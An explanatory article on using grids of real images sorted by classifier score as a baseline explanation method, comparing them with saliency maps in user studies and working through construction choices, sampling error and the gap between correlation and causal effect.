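# Example grids sorted by classifier score as a baseline explanation, and how they compare with saliency maps in user studies

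## Classifier scores, biases and the explanations being compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "wolf" or "husky", to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using constants learned from labelled pictures rather than set by a programmer. A network can be right most of the time even though nobody, including its makers, knows which properties of the pictures its answers depend on. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which produce something a person can look at to find out. The best-known kind for images is the saliency map, a heatmap over a single picture that marks the pixels to which an algorithm attributes the prediction.

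A much simpler method than a heatmap is to show people many real images, arranged by the classifier's score, and let them work out what the images at each end have in common. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) proposed this kind of grid as an easily produced baseline that more elaborate explanations ought to beat. Testing whether they do, or whether they beat other displays of examples, requires experiments with people.

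### From a picture to a score

An example classifier has two classes, husky and wolf, and receives a photograph of a husky standing in snow as a grid of pixel values. The layers of the network turn those values into a shorter list of numbers, called features, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present. A real network has hundreds or thousands of unnamed features, but this one has only three, to keep the arithmetic simple. They happen to measure a snowy background, a long muzzle and a husky's facial markings, and their values for this photograph are 2, 1 and 0.5.

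The last step is a weighted sum, f = w·z + b, where z is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant. With weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and a constant of −1, the sum comes to

f = (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) − (1 × 0.5) − 1 = 2.

This number is the classification score, or logit. Its sign gives the predicted class, with positive meaning wolf and negative meaning husky here. To get a probability, the classifier passes the logit through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Google's *Logistic regression*, a beginners' machine learning lesson, has a table that gives 0.50 for a logit of 0, 0.731 for 1 and 0.881 for 2. The husky's logit of 2 therefore means the classifier outputs "wolf" with a probability of about 88%. A logit is also called the log-odds because it is the natural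 logarithm of the odds. Here the odds are 0.881 to 0.119, or about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2.

The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, so images with different logits can have almost the same probability. Logits of 6 and 7, for example, become 0.998 and 0.999. With more than two classes, the network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For any pair of classes, the difference between their scores then serves as f.

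The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. In a two-class model, this is where the logit is 0 and the probability is one half. The boundary is a flat plane in the space of the example's features, but the layers between the pixels and those features bend it in pixel space. Nobody can draw it there, because a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

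Now put the same husky on grass, so that the snow feature drops from 2 to 0. The logit falls to −1, the probability of "wolf" to 0.269, and the prediction changes to "husky". The dog is the same dog, and the background alone has carried the picture across the boundary. This is a model bias: the classifier relies on an attribute that should have no part in defining the class. (Textbooks also call the constant b a "bias", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

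Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built almost exactly this classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The snow was a spurious signal, an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A spurious signal in the data does not always produce a bias in the trained model. Sixt and colleagues point out that how much a network uses such a signal depends on its architecture, training procedure and even random starting weights. Experimenters who want to know whether people can find a bias therefore have to check first that the model has it.

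In the more recent cases, researchers did not plant the bias. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes how CLIP, a widely used model trained on images paired with text, tends to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures with railway tracks, even when the object on them is unrelated to trains. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that combine a person performing one action with the background of another. CLIP's answer matched the background's action in 15.07% of cases and the person's in 4.32%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) still lists backgrounds as a particular source of errors in models of this type.

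### How a saliency map comes about

The usual algorithm is Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies, more than half of which used Grad-CAM. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are fairly high-level, such as parts of objects, but still have a position.

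The computation starts from the score y of the class in question, before any conversion to a probability. For every cell of every feature map, the algorithm works out the gradient of y, that is, how fast the class score would rise if the number in that cell went up slightly. It then averages the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map, which yields one weight per map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × (sum over all cells of ∂y/∂Aₖ),

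where Aₖ is the k-th feature map. Next it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results up cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

saliency map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).

Suppose there are two 2×2 feature maps. The first has 4 and 2 in its top row, zeros in its bottom row and a weight of 0.5. The second has 1 at top left, 3 at bottom left, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −1. Their weighted sum is 1 and 1 in the top row, and −3 and 0 in the bottom row. Setting the −3 to zero leaves a heatmap that highlights only the top half of the picture.

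The method discards negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes marked more than the intended object. In a two-class model, the discarded part is evidence for the other class, so a second map is needed to see it. The maps are also coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells covering the whole photograph in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used. A warm patch over a husky's face shows only a location, so it fits a classifier that uses the shape of the muzzle just as well as one that uses the colour of the fur.

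Other heatmap algorithms include perturbation methods, which change the image and record how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), for example, covered one portion of the image after another with a grey square. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) instead averages the gradient of the class score at each input pixel over about 50 copies of the image with random noise added, because the raw gradients look like speckle.

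### Explaining with examples

An explanation by example consists of real images selected or ordered using the model. A score-sorted grid covers the whole range of the logit, from images the model puts firmly in one class, through uncertain ones, to images it puts firmly in the other. A display of highest-scoring examples shows only the images that produce the largest values for a class or for a single unit inside the network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used such displays for units inside a network, as a simple baseline for synthetic images optimised to activate a unit strongly.

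A nearest-neighbour explanation instead shows the image being classified beside the training images closest to it in the classifier's features. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people three of these training images at a time.

A grid describes a model, whereas a saliency map or a set of nearest neighbours describes one prediction. To find a bias from saliency maps, a user has to look through several of them and generalise. A grid already places the images side by side, but it doesn't show which part of each image matters.

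### What the experiments compare

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested a classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight right and two wrong (a husky in snow and a wolf without it), and answered questions about how the algorithm might tell the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with the image regions behind each prediction marked, and answered again. Nearly half the students (12 of 27) mentioned snow or the background after seeing only the images and predictions, and 25 did after seeing the explanations.

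Even the 13 extra students may not all be due to the explanation. They were looking at the same photographs for a second time, just after thinking about what the classifier used, and a second look alone might have been enough for some of them. We can't tell how many, because no group took a second look without an explanation.

Studies therefore need a comparison condition. The most common is a predictions-only condition, in which people see images and the model's outputs with no sorting or added explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) added a further control, in which some participants got a heatmap computed from the image without reference to the classifier, in case any heatmap at all makes people pay closer attention. Sixt and colleagues used a stronger baseline, the sorted grid. They argue that people can always inspect a model's outputs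 themselves and sometimes find real faults that way, as when ordinary users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. Among studies of simple image classification, Müller found two that reported a benefit from saliency maps, but both had measured it against chance, a baseline that almost any condition would beat.

It also matters whether each participant sees one condition or several. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one, and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, the same participant goes through several, so differences in ability between people cancel out and the study needs fewer participants. But what people learn in one condition stays with them in the next. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, dealt with this by counterbalancing,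 so that half the participants got one type of explanation first and half got the other first. Counterbalancing works less well when the task is to discover a bias, because a participant who has spotted the snow in one condition still knows about it in the next. In Müller's sample, pure between-subjects and pure within-subjects designs each made up 22.1% of the studies, and nearly half mixed the two.

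The studies also differ in what participants have to do. In bias discovery, participants say which attributes a model relies on, and the experimenter checks their answers against a known truth. Sixt and colleagues had participants rate five attributes of cartoon-like animals as relevant or irrelevant to the model. The researchers could establish the truth because the images were synthetic, which let them change one attribute at a time and measure how the logit changed.

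In forward prediction, people guess what the model will output for a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) had 64 people study 12 pictures with known outcomes, then asked them whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in a similar picture. Colin and colleagues showed explanations only while people were learning, not during the test. Otherwise, a heatmap that gave away the model's answer would let people score perfectly without understanding the model.

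In the remaining task, participants judge whether a single prediction is right. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants an image, the predicted label (say, "lorikeet") and the model's confidence, with or without an explanation, and asked them to answer yes or no. Participants who can recognize a lorikeet can answer without knowing how the classifier works. Those who can't may still get it wrong, even if they understand the classifier perfectly.

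There is little reason to expect success at one task to carry over to another. A person may correctly report that colour matters to a model and still mispredict its output, since prediction requires knowing how much colour matters relative to everything else. Conversely, a person can often predict the output correctly by matching a new picture to a similar old one, without having to name any attribute. Müller found a similar split across the literature. Saliency maps usually helped with tasks about the model only when the model's prediction was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the prediction was right.

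Buçinca and colleagues tested this directly with a simulated system that judged whether meals were high in fat. People who had to predict the system's answer preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar plates of food. People who had to judge the meals themselves preferred a list of ingredients, although they caught more of the system's errors when shown similar plates. Results can vary even within a single task. Colin and colleagues ran the same forward-prediction procedure on three sets of images. Some saliency maps helped people predict a husky-and-wolf classifier and one that sorted leaves, but none helped with a model that often confused two species of fox.

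## How a grid of examples sorted by score is built

A score-sorted grid takes a trained classifier, a supply of images and the score the classifier gives each one. It needs nothing from the network's internal layers, so the same procedure works for any image classifier that outputs a score. Sixt and colleagues built theirs for a classifier of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has a spine of four blocks in a row, with four more blocks as legs. One pair of Peeky's legs sits further in towards the middle of the body, and the same pair on Stretchy sits further out. The procedure has five steps:

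1. Take images that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Run the classifier on each image and record the logit.
3. Divide the logits into five ranges, from lowest to highest.
4. Pick images at random from each range and stack them in a column.
5. Label the columns. Here the labels were "very certain" and "certain" for Peeky on one side, "unsure" in the middle, and "certain" and "very certain" for Stretchy on the other.

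The first step matters because a network can partly memorise its training pictures, so its scores for them may be poor evidence of which attributes it uses on new pictures.

The columns are labelled with words because plain scores had not helped participants in the earlier cat-and-horse study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, as Schüßler reports in *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*. In that study, each example came with a score between 0 and 1 and a red line marking the threshold above which the network assigned the label. (Schüßler worked on both studies, and the joint papers spell the name Schuessler.)

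### From 150 images to 50

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) published the first version in *Two4Two*. It was three times as long, with 30 rows of five images, and placed confident Stretchy predictions on the far left, confident Peeky predictions on the far right and borderline cases in the middle. The researchers kept this layout through ten pilot studies because people could quickly scan down a column for shared features and along a row for differences.

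In 2022, Sixt and colleagues used a grid of 50 images in ten rows of five because, they explain, participants in their pilot studies had limited attention. Schuessler and colleagues had earlier given the same reason for choosing 30 rows, and neither team reports how many images people actually looked at, so 50 is a sensible judgement rather than a measured optimum. The grid also had to match two other displays. One showed counterfactual images, which are generated versions of a picture, changed so that the score moves towards the other class. The other showed a concept-based explanation, which highlights the image regions that match a pattern in the network's internal activations. All three displays had the same number of rows and columns so that no group of participants saw more pictures than another.

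A shorter grid is easier to take in but more likely to misrepresent the images it samples. If 70% of the images the model confidently calls Stretchy are red, the chance that half or fewer are red in a random column is about 2% for a column of 30 and about 15% for a column of ten.

### Where to cut the scores

The third step leaves the most room for choice. Suppose 1,000 held-out photographs of huskies and wolves have logits between −10 and 10, with positive meaning wolf. If the builder divides that range into five bands of equal width, the bands contain 420, 60, 40, 60 and 420 images. The classifier is confident, so most of the images fall in the two end bands.

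One option is to use the bands as the columns. Another is to sort all the images by logit and put the first 200 in the first column, the next 200 in the second, and so on.

| Column | Equal width | Equal count |
|---|---|---|
| Very certain husky | 420 images, logits −10 to −6 | 200 images, all from the lowest band |
| Certain husky | 60 images, logits −6 to −2 | 200 images, all from the lowest band |
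| Unsure | 40 images, logits −2 to 2 | 200 images: 20, 60, 40, 60 and 20 from the five bands |
| Certain wolf | 60 images, logits 2 to 6 | 200 images, all from the highest band |
| Very certain wolf | 420 images, logits 6 to 10 | 200 images, all from the highest band |

With bands of equal width, the "unsure" column is drawn from the 40 pictures to which the classifier assigns a probability of "wolf" between 12% and 88%. With bands of equal count, it is drawn from 200 pictures, of which only those 40 belong to the middle equal-width band. On average, a column of ten would then contain two pictures from that middle band, six from the bands on either side of it and two from the outermost bands, where the classifier's confidence is above 99%, so the label "unsure" would be wrong for most of them. The "certain" and "very certain" columns would be hard to tell apart, because both would come entirely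 from the ends of the scale.

Equal widths also have a drawback, because the middle range has few pictures but must fill as many places as the crowded ends. A ten-row grid would use a quarter of the 40 middle pictures, and a 30-row grid would use three quarters. With a few hundred photographs instead of 1,000, the middle column might not fill. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented animals, because they can always render more. *two4two Image Dataset Generator*, the page for the software that draws Peeky and Stretchy, offers an example set of 300,000 images.

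Neither rule guarantees that the decision boundary falls in the middle column. With equal-width columns and logits from −4 to 12, the middle column would cover 2.4 to 5.6, and the classifier would give every picture under "unsure" at least a 91% probability of "wolf". Equal counts fail when one class is much more common. With 300 predicted huskies and 700 predicted wolves, the middle 200 pictures are all predicted wolves. Placing the cuts symmetrically around zero, for example at −6, −2, 2 and 6, prevents both problems.

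Dividing the probability into fifths, instead of the logit, would also keep the boundary in the middle, but the three middle columns together would cover only probabilities from 20% to 80%, or logits from about −1.4 to 1.4. Those three columns would therefore share at most the 40 pictures of the middle band.

Sixt and colleagues write that each column covers "20% of the logit values", which could mean a fifth of the span from the lowest logit to the highest, or a fifth of the images. In their preregistered plans, they describe each column as a score range and add that similarly rated images go in the same column. That suggests equal score ranges but doesn't rule out equal numbers of images, since 200 consecutive images in score order also cover a range of scores. Anyone who wants to copy the grid exactly should check the code released with the paper.

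For Peeky and Stretchy, the two rules probably gave similar columns. The researchers had spread the leg positions evenly from fully in to fully out, and when they changed only the legs, a straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in how far the logit moved. The logits should therefore have been fairly evenly spread too, so each fifth of their range would hold about a fifth of the images. The ambiguity matters more for photographs, where the scores may pile up at the ends as they do in the table.

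### More classes, chosen images and true labels

Sixt and colleagues tested only a two-class model. For more classes, they suggest contrasting two at a time by sorting images by the difference between their logits. The builder has to leave out images for which a third class wins. For example, a photograph of a teapot might score 1 for wolf, 1 for husky and 9 for teapot. The difference between wolf and husky is 0, so the photograph would land in the unsure column even though the classifier confidently classifies it as a teapot.

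The number of grids also grows quickly with the number of classes. Twenty classes make 190 pairs, or 9,500 images at 50 per grid. Schüßler is unsure whether the multi-class version would work, because people would have to inspect more examples. Colin and colleagues, discussing their own prediction experiments, point out that any problem with many classes can be turned into one target class against everything else. Twenty classes would then need only 20 grids, but the "everything else" end of each grid would mix 19 classes, and a reader would struggle to find anything those pictures have in common.

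The examples in a column can also be picked by hand instead of at random. Picking the clearest cases could make a real pattern easier to see, but it could just as well create a false one. If a builder who suspects the classifier relies on snow fills the wolf column with ten snowy pictures, the reader can't tell whether snow is common among high-scoring images or only among the chosen ones. Schüßler also notes that seeing correct classifications can raise people's trust in a model and seeing incorrect ones can lower it, and recommends showing both.

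Choosing which columns to show is less risky than choosing which pictures to show. Participants in the 2022 study concentrated on the two "very certain" columns and the "unsure" one, so Schüßler suggests focusing on those. Fifty images would then allow 16 or 17 per column instead of ten, making an unrepresentative sample less likely.

Sorting by score puts right and wrong predictions in the same column. The cat-and-horse study kept them apart, with six pictures in which the network had correctly found the object, three in which it had missed the object and three in which it had reported an object that wasn't there. Schüßler considers the mixed arrangement an improvement. It worked without true labels because participants had learned to tell Peeky from Stretchy and could usually see for themselves when the model was wrong. (Some animals had legs so close to the halfway point that nobody could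 have told.)

When the images show unfamiliar leaves or dog breeds, the builder has to decide whether to print the true labels. Colin and colleagues left them out of their experiments, arguing that they serve no purpose there and can bias participants. That seems right when the aim is to learn what changes the score, because the score doesn't depend on the true label. But labels can help someone looking for the cause of errors. A husky in the "very certain wolf" column is a strong clue, and a reader who can't tell huskies from wolves will miss it without the label.

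### Earlier displays sorted by score

Well before 2021, people who build classifiers had software that arranged examples by score. *ModelTracker* (Amershi, Chickering and colleagues, 2015) presented an interactive display meant to replace many of the usual summary statistics and graphs, and to let practitioners examine individual errors without switching tools. According to *Manifold* (2018), a paper on a later debugging tool, the display positions each example by its prediction score, so examples with similar scores sit close together. Amershi and colleagues followed practitioners for six months and found that they used the display often and at every stage of model building. In a controlled debugging experiment, participants preferred it to traditional tools and built models that were no worse. This is evidence that people like working with such a display, but it doesn't establish that they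 understand their models any better.

Other tools handle multi-class classifiers. Squares shows histograms of the prediction scores side by side and lets users view the distributions at several levels of detail, according to the survey *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (2017). Katehara, Beauxis-Aussalet and Alsallakh built Classilist, described in *Prediction Scores as a Window into Classifier Behavior* (2017), which lets users examine the scores class by class and relate them to the underlying examples and to whether the classifier got them right.

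Histograms like these show how many examples received each score. The grid doesn't, since each column has ten pictures whether it is drawn from 40 images or 420. But the grid shows all its pictures at once, and a participant with no training in machine learning can start comparing them without operating any software.

### Explanation, or no explanation

Sixt and colleagues call the grid a "baseline explanation technique". Colin and colleagues describe people's accuracy with the same grid as their accuracy "when no explanations are provided", and say the study found none of the tested explanations useful.

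Colin and colleagues' description has some merit. A grid contains only images and the model's outputs, and the no-explanation group in their own experiments also studied images together with the model's predictions. Sixt and colleagues encourage this reading when they ask whether modern methods beat "simply inspecting input/output pairs".

But their participants got more than input/output pairs. The grid grouped images with similar scores and covered the whole range from one class to the other. A person given 50 shuffled pictures, each labelled only "Peeky" or "Stretchy", could not reconstruct that order, because the labels don't include the model's certainty. The participants also watched a video on how to use the grid and had to pass a test before starting. Schüßler lists the test's statements. Participants had to reject the claims that one row of images is enough to find the relevant characteristics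 and that, if a model uses the background, every "very certain Stretchy" picture will have the same background colour.

Schüßler counts examples as one type of explanation and defines a baseline as a viable alternative that stands in for the method under test, so the grid can be both an explanation and a baseline. Describing it as both is more useful, because calling the grid "no explanation" changes what the results mean. In the 2022 study, counterfactual images did about as well overall as the grid, which suggests they were of no help if the grid explains nothing. But if the grid does explain something, both may have taught people a good deal. Sixt and colleagues had no group that saw the same 50 pictures unsorted, with only the predicted class, so their study can't distinguish between these readings or show how much the sorting itself contributes.

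## What a sorted grid shows about the decision boundary, and what it hides

Someone reading a score-sorted grid compares how often an attribute turns up in each column. If nine of the ten "very certain wolf" pictures have snow in them, five of the "unsure" ones and four of the "very certain husky" ones, then snow is associated with the score. If about half the animals in every column face left, the direction they face is not. In symbols, the reader is estimating

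P(A | f in column j),

which is the probability that a picture has attribute A, given that its logit f falls in the range of column j. An attribute is associated with the score if this probability changes from column to column.

A relevant attribute doesn't have to appear in every picture at one end of the grid, but many of the people tested by Sixt and colleagues expected it to. One participant saw blue animals of both kinds in the grid and decided that colour didn't matter: "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most participants who reasoned this way failed to find the colour bias, while thinking in terms of "more likely" helped others deal with the exceptions.

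Another limit is that the frequencies give the share of confident wolves that have snow, not the share of snowy pictures that the classifier confidently calls wolves. Take the 1,000 photographs from the earlier example, with 420, 60, 40, 60 and 420 in the five equal-width bands, and suppose snow appears in 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 40% of them, from the wolf end to the husky end. Then 378 of the 626 snowy photographs, or 60%, are in the "very certain wolf" band. In a grid with ten pictures per column, the same frequencies give 28 snowy pictures, of which nine, or 32%, are in that column. To work out the share of snowy pictures that the classifier confidently calls wolves, a reader would also need the number of images in each score range.

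### Which distance the columns measure

Since the score is zero on the decision boundary, it is natural to read the columns as distances from it. This is correct in the space of the classifier's features. In the weighted sum f = w·z + b, moving the features z at right angles to the weights w leaves f unchanged, so the shortest way to the boundary runs straight along w. A step of length d in that direction changes f by d × ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The distance to the boundary is therefore

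distance = |f| / ||w||.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest step to the boundary as −f × w/||w||². For the husky in snow, the features were 2, 1 and 0.5, the weights 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and the logit 2. The length of w is √3.5, or about 1.87, so the picture lies about 1.07 from the boundary. The step takes the features to about 1.14, 0.71 and 1.07, where the logit is 0. It lowers the snow and muzzle features and raises the husky-markings feature, each in proportion to its weight.

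Because ||w|| is the same for every picture, sorting by logit and sorting by signed distance in feature space give the same order. For more than two classes, *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the distance to the boundary between classes i and j as the difference between their logits divided by ||wᵢ − wⱼ||. This divisor can differ between pairs of classes, so a logit difference of 4 may be a longer distance in a wolf-and-husky grid than in a wolf-and-fox grid, although the order within each grid is still right.

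A picture in the "very certain" column may be only a tiny, carefully chosen change in its pixels away from the other class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would alter a network's answer. For the network GoogLeNet, the average change needed was about 0.2% of the size of the image (measuring both as the square root of the sum of squared pixel values). One such change, too slight to notice, switched the answer from "whale" to "turtle". Random noise, however, seldom changes a network's answer. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes from these two findings that the boundary is close to most natural images in a few directions and further away in most others.

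Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit puts images in the same order as their pixel distance from the decision boundary. That distance can't be computed exactly for a deep network, so they estimated it by searching for the smallest change to each of 10,000 test images that would change the network's answer. They studied networks trained to resist such changes. For most of these, the gap between the two highest logits tracked the estimated distance, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. At 0.86, the two measures agree on the order of roughly 93% of image pairs. Two networks had much weaker correlations. The researchers doubt that pixel distance means much for ordinary networks, because practically every image is close to the boundary. A grid made for an ordinary classifier therefore shouldn't be read as showing how easily its answers change.

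### Why the unsure pictures may have nothing in common

Sorting reduces the whole list of features to one number, and very different lists can produce the same number. With the weights above and the constant of −1, all three of these pictures have a logit of exactly 0:

| Picture | Snow | Long muzzle | Husky markings | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-muzzled animal on grass, no markings | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 |
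| Clearly marked husky in deep snow | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 0 |
| Blurred animal on patchy snow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 − 1 = 0 |

In the second picture, strong evidence for each class cancels out, while in the third there is little evidence of any kind. Both belong in the "unsure" column, so the pictures there may have no common feature for a viewer to find. The end columns are usually easier to read because a very high score takes a lot of evidence for one class, though that evidence may differ between pictures.

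Sixt and colleagues measured how much of a picture's movement in feature space does not affect the score. Changing the position of the legs, which defines the two animals, moved the features by 70.8 units on average, at an angle of 79.9 degrees to w. Changing the background moved them 60.3 units, at 89.7 degrees, nearly perpendicular to w. Only movement along w affects the score, so two pictures with different backgrounds can be far apart in feature space and still share a column.

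In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can also run backwards, from its final values to an image. Some of those values are the logits, and the rest play no part in the classification. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. A search procedure gave nearly the same result on a standard network. A grid of real photographs wouldn't contain these constructed images, but they make it hard to argue that images with the same score must look alike in some way.

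### Ten pictures are a small sample

The frequencies a reader compares are also only estimates. Suppose snow appears in 60% of all "very certain wolf" pictures and 40% of all "very certain husky" pictures, and the builder draws ten at random from each. On average the wolf column will have six snowy pictures and the husky column four, but in about a quarter of such grids the wolf column will have the same number as the husky column or fewer.

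There is a neat way to work this out. Count the pictures with snow in the wolf column, and add the pictures without snow in the husky column. Each of the 20 pictures adds one to this total, S, with probability 0.6, and the wolf column has more snow exactly when S is above 10. The chance of a tie or a reversal is therefore

P(S ≤ 10) = sum over k from 0 to 10 of C(20, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.245,

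where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 20. The two columns tie 11.7% of the time, and 12.8% of the time the husky column has more snow. With 30 pictures per column there are 60 pictures in all, the threshold becomes 30, and the chance of a tie or reversal falls to 7.5%.

Looking beyond the two end columns helps only to a limited extent, because the inner columns add pictures but also bring the two frequencies closer together. If the frequency of snow falls from 60% to 40% across the columns in steps of five percentage points, pooling the two wolf columns and comparing them with the two husky columns still gives a tie or a reversal about 21% of the time.

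It is about as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a pattern where there is none. If half the pictures have some attribute, whatever their score, the counts in two end columns of ten pictures each will differ by four or more 11.5% of the time. Someone who checks five such attributes, unrelated to each other, has a 46% chance of finding at least one gap that large. With 30 pictures per column, a gap of the same proportion (12 pictures or more) appears only about 0.3% of the time for any one attribute.

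People are unlikely to allow enough for this. Tversky and Kahneman (1982) argued that people intuitively apply the law of large numbers to small numbers too, so they expect even a small sample to resemble its population. A simple precaution is to draw a second grid from the same supply of images. For an attribute unrelated to the score, a gap of four or more in the same direction will appear in both grids only about 0.7% of the time.

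### An attribute that merely goes along with the real cue

A sorted grid can also make a classifier appear to use a feature it ignores, and larger samples don't fix this. Imagine a classifier that separates gulls from pigeons using only the shape of the bill. The sea is in the background of 80% of the gull photographs and 10% of the pigeon photographs. Sorting by score separates the two species, so the sea will appear in about 80% of the "very certain gull" column, about 10% of the "very certain pigeon" column, and about 45% of the unsure column if it holds equal numbers of both birds. A reader who sees this trend could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier uses the sea.

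The grid does contain some evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the sea alone, because about two of the ten high-scoring gulls will be inland. This doesn't show that the sea has no effect, since a classifier that used both the bill and the sea might also give a high score to an inland gull with a clear enough bill. The grid may also show no inland gulls. If 95% of the gulls were by the sea, a random column of ten would have none 60% of the time.

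To find out, the researcher has to change the background and leave the bird alone. If the logit stays the same when a car park replaces the sea, the classifier doesn't rely on the sea in that picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn this into a measure. For an attribute C that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

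effect of C = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where E is the average over pictures, f is the classifier's output, and "do" means that someone has set the attribute while leaving everything else as it was. The comparison without "do", E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0], takes the pictures as they come. A reader of a grid has only this second kind of evidence, seen from the other side: which attributes go with a score instead of which scores go with an attribute.

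Goyal and colleagues tested how much a feature's correlation with a network's output can differ from its effect on that output. They used a small network that classified drawings of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. When the researchers changed only the bars' colour, the average output moved by 0.00, so the network was ignoring colour. But the average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars, because more of the red bars were horizontal. TCAV, a method for finding concepts in a network's internal activations, gave colour an importance of 0.76 out of 1. A sorted grid drawn from the same mix of pictures would have about 60% red bars at the horizontal end and 40% at the vertical end, even though the network ignored colour.

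When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did rely on colour. The true effect was 0.58, while the plain comparison gave 1.00. So an association can occur with no reliance, some reliance or a great deal. The difficulty of the intended task also matters. In a further test with photographs, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into some of the scenes. They chose two classes that are easy to confuse, bathrooms and showers, because networks tended to ignore the object when the classes were easy to tell apart.

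Changing one attribute can show whether it affects the classifier's score, but it can be hard to change that attribute alone. Recolouring a drawn bar is easy, but replacing the sea behind a gull may also alter the light on its feathers. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the altered pictures, and the results depended on how they used it. In one version of the bars experiment, where the true effect of colour was 0.39, they estimated 0.44 when they generated both pictures of each pair from scratch, but 0.04 when they started from a real picture and generated only its recoloured partner. Most people would have concluded from the second estimate that colour hardly mattered. Researchers also have to name an attribute before they can change it, and a grid can suggest candidates.

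Another solution is to build the grid from pictures in which the attribute occurs independently of every other feature, for example with the sea behind half the gulls and half the pigeons. The sea is then uncorrelated with the bill, so if the sea's frequency still changes across the columns by more than chance would explain, the classifier must be using it. Sixt and colleagues drew their grid from pictures in which rounder blocks tended to go with outward legs. Block shape would have varied across those columns even if the network had ignored it, so they had to change the shape on its own to establish that it had a modest effect.

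Readers probably won't make this distinction unprompted. Kelley and Athy (2009) gave people observation and intervention tasks, and the participants' judgments about causes followed the correlation in the sample they observed rather than the probabilities in the interventions.

### Biases that leave the columns looking even

Besides leading readers to infer too much, a sorted grid can show them too little, including about the predictions closest to the decision boundary, where one might expect it to be most informative.

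Suppose half of a large set of husky and wolf photographs contain snow, independently of the animal. The evidence from the animal alone, a, is spread evenly from −9 (husky) to 9 (wolf), and the grid's columns split at logits of −6, −2, 2 and 6. Three classifiers score the photographs. The first uses only a. The second adds 1 to the logit if there is snow and subtracts 1 if there isn't. The third does the same, but only when the animal is hard to identify, with a between −1 and 1.

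| Classifier | Snow in each column, from very certain husky to very certain wolf | Predictions that depend on snow |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores snow | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0% |
| Uses snow in every picture | 33%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 67% | 11% |
| Uses snow only in close cases | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 11% |

Adding or removing snow changes the second and third classifiers' answers on exactly the same pictures. Yet the third classifier's grid has the same frequencies of snow as an unbiased classifier's grid. Every picture the bias affects falls in the "unsure" column, where snowy animals just on the wolf side balance snowless ones just on the husky side. Splitting that column at a score of zero would expose the bias, because snow would appear in 75% of the pictures on the wolf side and 25% on the husky side. An even number of columns, with a cut at the boundary, is therefore better for finding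 biases of this kind.

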